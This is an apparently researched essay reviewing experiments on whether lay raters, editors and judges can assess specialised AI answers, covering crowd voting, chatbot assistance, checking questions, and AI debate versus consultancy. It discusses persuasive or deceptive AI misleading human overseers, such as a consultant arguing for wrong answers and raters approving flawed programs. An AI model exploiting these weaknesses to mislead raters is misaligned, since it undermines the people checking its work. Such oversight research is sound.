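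As a group, the non-experts judged these specialised answers well. Accepting any answer that more than half of them called accurate would have classified all 15 correctly. Every accurate answer won at least 61.7% approval, and no inaccurate one won more than 35.7%. Individuals did much worse, giving the correct verdict 69% of the time if a neutral response counts as a failure.

The two inaccurate answers that participants found hardest to reject concerned chest pain and headache with disturbed vision, where a missed error could be dangerous. Among people who took a side, only 54% called the headache answer inaccurate, so the majority in a smaller crowd of 11 such people would reject it only about 60% of the time.

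The test may also have been easier than judging a chatbot's natural mistakes. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI tool to write both accurate and inaccurate answers, so the errors were deliberate, not mistakes left over after training that rewards persuasiveness. They labelled the answers themselves by comparing them with standard medical knowledge. No clinician checked the labels, so participants may have got credit for making the same mistakes as the researchers.

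In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants rated medical responses written by doctors on a health website or generated by an AI model. Physicians labelled the AI's responses as high or low accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell the AI's responses from the doctors'. They rated the AI's high-accuracy responses as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' responses, and rated its low-accuracy responses about the same as the doctors'.

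These were ratings of quality, so they don't give a hit rate or a false approval rate. Participants may have noticed some difference in accuracy within the AI's responses, since the more accurate ones did better against the doctors'. But a company would learn very little from such ratings if it had to choose between a doctor's response and an inaccurate one from an AI. The contrast with Denecke and Gabarron's result may arise because lay people can recognise deliberately bad advice but have more trouble with an AI's unintended mistakes. The two studies also differed in their questions and rating scales, so this explanation remains a guess.

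### Editors and junior researchers

Companies that distrust lay raters can hire people with credentials, but credentials don't guarantee accuracy. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked two groups to sort 120 research ideas in management into four tiers of quality, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. One group was made up of 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and the other of 174 junior researchers, mostly doctoral students and postdocs. The reference label was the standing of the journal that had published the work.

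| | Editors | Junior researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings per idea | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Accuracy of one rater | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Most popular verdict, leaving out ties | 41.6% | 40.8% |
| Same, counting ties as failures | 30.8% | 35.0% |

The two groups' votes were almost equally accurate, though the juniors had far more votes per idea. To compare panels of equal size, Gong and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples of juniors, whose votes were right 36.1% of the time. That is 5.5 points below the editors, but the editors' figure has a margin of error of about 10 points because it is based on only 89 ideas. The data fit either a modest advantage for editors or none. If the advantage is real, adding more juniors made up for it.

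How ties are counted matters because about three votes spread over four options often produce no winner. The editors tied on 31 of the 120 ideas and the juniors on 17. A company that needs a verdict on every idea can't leave ties out, and if it counted them as failures, the juniors would come out ahead, as the last row shows. Breaking ties at random would narrow that gap.

Editors who were more senior, more confident or more familiar with a topic were no more accurate than the others. The editors' agreement on the exact tier was close to chance, but they agreed moderately on which ideas were better. Their poor score may therefore be partly due to drawing the lines between tiers in different places.

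The ideas did contain usable clues, since a small AI model trained on 4,479 other ideas and the tiers of the journals that published them was right 59.2% of the time. But a journal's standing is an imperfect measure of an idea's quality, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, and the raters saw only the research question and theory, without the methods or results that editors normally rely on. The experiment shows that editors can't predict a journal's tier well from such a summary, but pharmacists could still be better than laypeople at judging a drug interaction, which has a factual answer that pharmacists learn.

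### More time, smaller questions and AI arguments

Raters who can't judge an answer from their own knowledge might do better with help. Recchia and colleagues tested several kinds of help, using questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that very few people speak. In the first of their two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. They began without help, then questioned a chatbot they knew was usually but not always right. They spent about seven minutes per question.

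Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but copying the chatbot's original answers would have scored 75%. Participants saw 192 questions that the chatbot had originally got wrong and ended up with the right answer to 72 of them (37.5%). Their overall accuracy implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the chatbot was right. If those averages applied to each question, a large crowd's majority vote would match the chatbot's answer every time. The crowd would score 75%, more than the average participant, but would catch none of the chatbot's errors.

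Even the 72 successes overstate people's ability to spot an error. In 20 of them, the chatbot argued for the right answer when asked again. In another 40, participants got it to contradict itself or worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against an AI that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

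Half the participants first read two arguments by the chatbot, one for each option. This is a simple form of AI critique, because one argument always opposes the chatbot's preferred answer. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and the planned tests found no overall benefit. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who had read the arguments were right more often than those who had not. A company would want this benefit from a critique, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, so the result needs confirmation.

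In the second experiment, where online research made people more confident even in wrong answers, participants had more time and could use outside sources. The 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions. Half of them received guidance in the form of smaller questions to help check the answer. For example, for a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", the list included a suggestion to look up the exact meanings of two verbs, one meaning "cry" and the other "scream".

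| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Online research only | 74% |
| Online research with the AI's checking questions | 73% |
| Copying the AI's answer | 75% |

Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer unread. Experts thought that for each wrong answer, at least one of the checking questions was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. But often fewer than half of the questions on a list were useful in this way, and participants had to find those and interpret the results. Searching improved crowds' judgements of news articles, but a news story may have a published correction, whereas a point of evidence law has to be worked out from general rules.

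Splitting an answer into parts could still help if different raters checked each part. Suppose an answer is correct only if five separate steps are, and each rater judges a step correctly 90% of the time. One rater who checks all five steps judges them all correctly only 59% of the time. If five independent raters vote on each step, the majority is right on any given step 99.1% of the time and on all five 95.8% of the time. This works only if non-experts can judge each step well and the steps leave nothing out. For example, raters could correctly confirm every statement about two medicines and still miss that the chatbot left out a third.

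Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot were less likely to be right. This suggests that much of the benefit came from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the chatbot. That strategy improves accuracy as long as people know things the chatbot doesn't, which is becoming less likely on specialised questions.

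People might instead learn from experience when to trust an AI. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss several questions with an assistant that at first was either always right or always wrong, then measured how often it persuaded them on a final question. When participants were told after each conversation whether their answer was correct, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a record of being wrong did not make the assistant less persuasive. Assistants that argued for a true answer were also little more persuasive than those that argued for a false one, except when participants were already very confident. A company could give raters feedback on questions with known answers, but not on the questions it needs them to judge.

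### Debate before a lay judge

In an AI debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The judge may be unable to find the flaw in a wrong answer, but the opposing AI has a reason to point it out. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant is therefore right 50% of the time.

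The best-known evidence for debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debaters had read a story, while the judges saw only short extracts from it. With the most persuasive AI models as debaters, the judges' accuracy was as follows.

| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
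| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that making debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth. A more persuasive consultant had the opposite effect, because judges agreed with it more often whether or not it was right. This may explain why their result is compatible with that of Wen and colleagues. Training an AI to persuade is risky when nobody argues back, but a persuasive opponent can make the flaws in a wrong answer easier to see.

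Debate has not always helped with reading questions. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues, whom Wen and colleagues cite, reported that two-turn debates didn't help people answer hard ones. The judges in the 2024 experiment also differed from non-experts judging specialised answers, because they could have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it. A well-chosen quotation could therefore settle a question for them, but a quotation from a pharmacology textbook may not help someone who doesn't understand it.

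*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to test debate on a real gap in skill. Five people with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. They could question the AIs and search the web. The first pilot used easy code and GPT-4 Turbo, and the second used harder code and Claude 3 Opus. Each included ten debates and ten consultancies.

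| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot, easy code | 8 of 10 correct | 10 of 10 correct |
| Second pilot, harder code | 8 of 10 correct | 9 of 10 correct |

The judges did well under both methods, and 20 verdicts on each are too few to show which was better. The researchers dropped the project because the judges had done too well with a single consultant. The AIs argued so poorly for wrong answers that non-programmers could tell the answers were wrong. One consultant, asked why a function that counted sentences beginning with "I" would return 1 for the text "Hello world", appealed to the code's "abstract" and "metaphorical" meaning. On the harder code, AIs defending the correct output also made many mistakes.

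The write-up therefore doesn't treat the pilots as evidence against debate. They couldn't show whether debate protects lay judges from a skilled and misleading AI, because no such AI took part. They are also weak evidence that lay people can judge code, since Claude refused to help when the instructions hinted at misleading anyone. By contrast, Wen and colleagues found that trained programmers approved nearly half of a model's wrong programs, though no one had told the model to deceive. They say few experiments have tried AI critiques, debate or splitting up tasks on errors that are both subtle and misleading.

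More recent experiments have mostly replaced the human judge with a weaker AI, which is cheaper and allows many more debates. Elasky and Nakasako found that debate gave no meaningful improvement over consultancy on programming and abstract reasoning puzzles, with GPT-5-nano judging GPT-5-mini and a small Qwen model judging a larger one. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used stronger models and covered code, logic and mathematics. It found that debate did improve on consultancy, but only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Debate helped, for example, when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6 and when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro.

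A layperson may follow an argument that a weak AI judge can't, or the reverse. Still, a threshold of this kind is plausible for people, because a judge has to understand an objection well enough to see that it succeeds. A rater who can't follow either side of a debate about liver enzymes can only guess or judge by tone.

If 100 raters read the same debate and the AI defending the truth argues badly, all of them may be misled. A company could give each small group of raters a separate debate, so that one poorly argued debate affects only a few votes. That wouldn't help on questions where the wrong answer is easier to defend in every debate.
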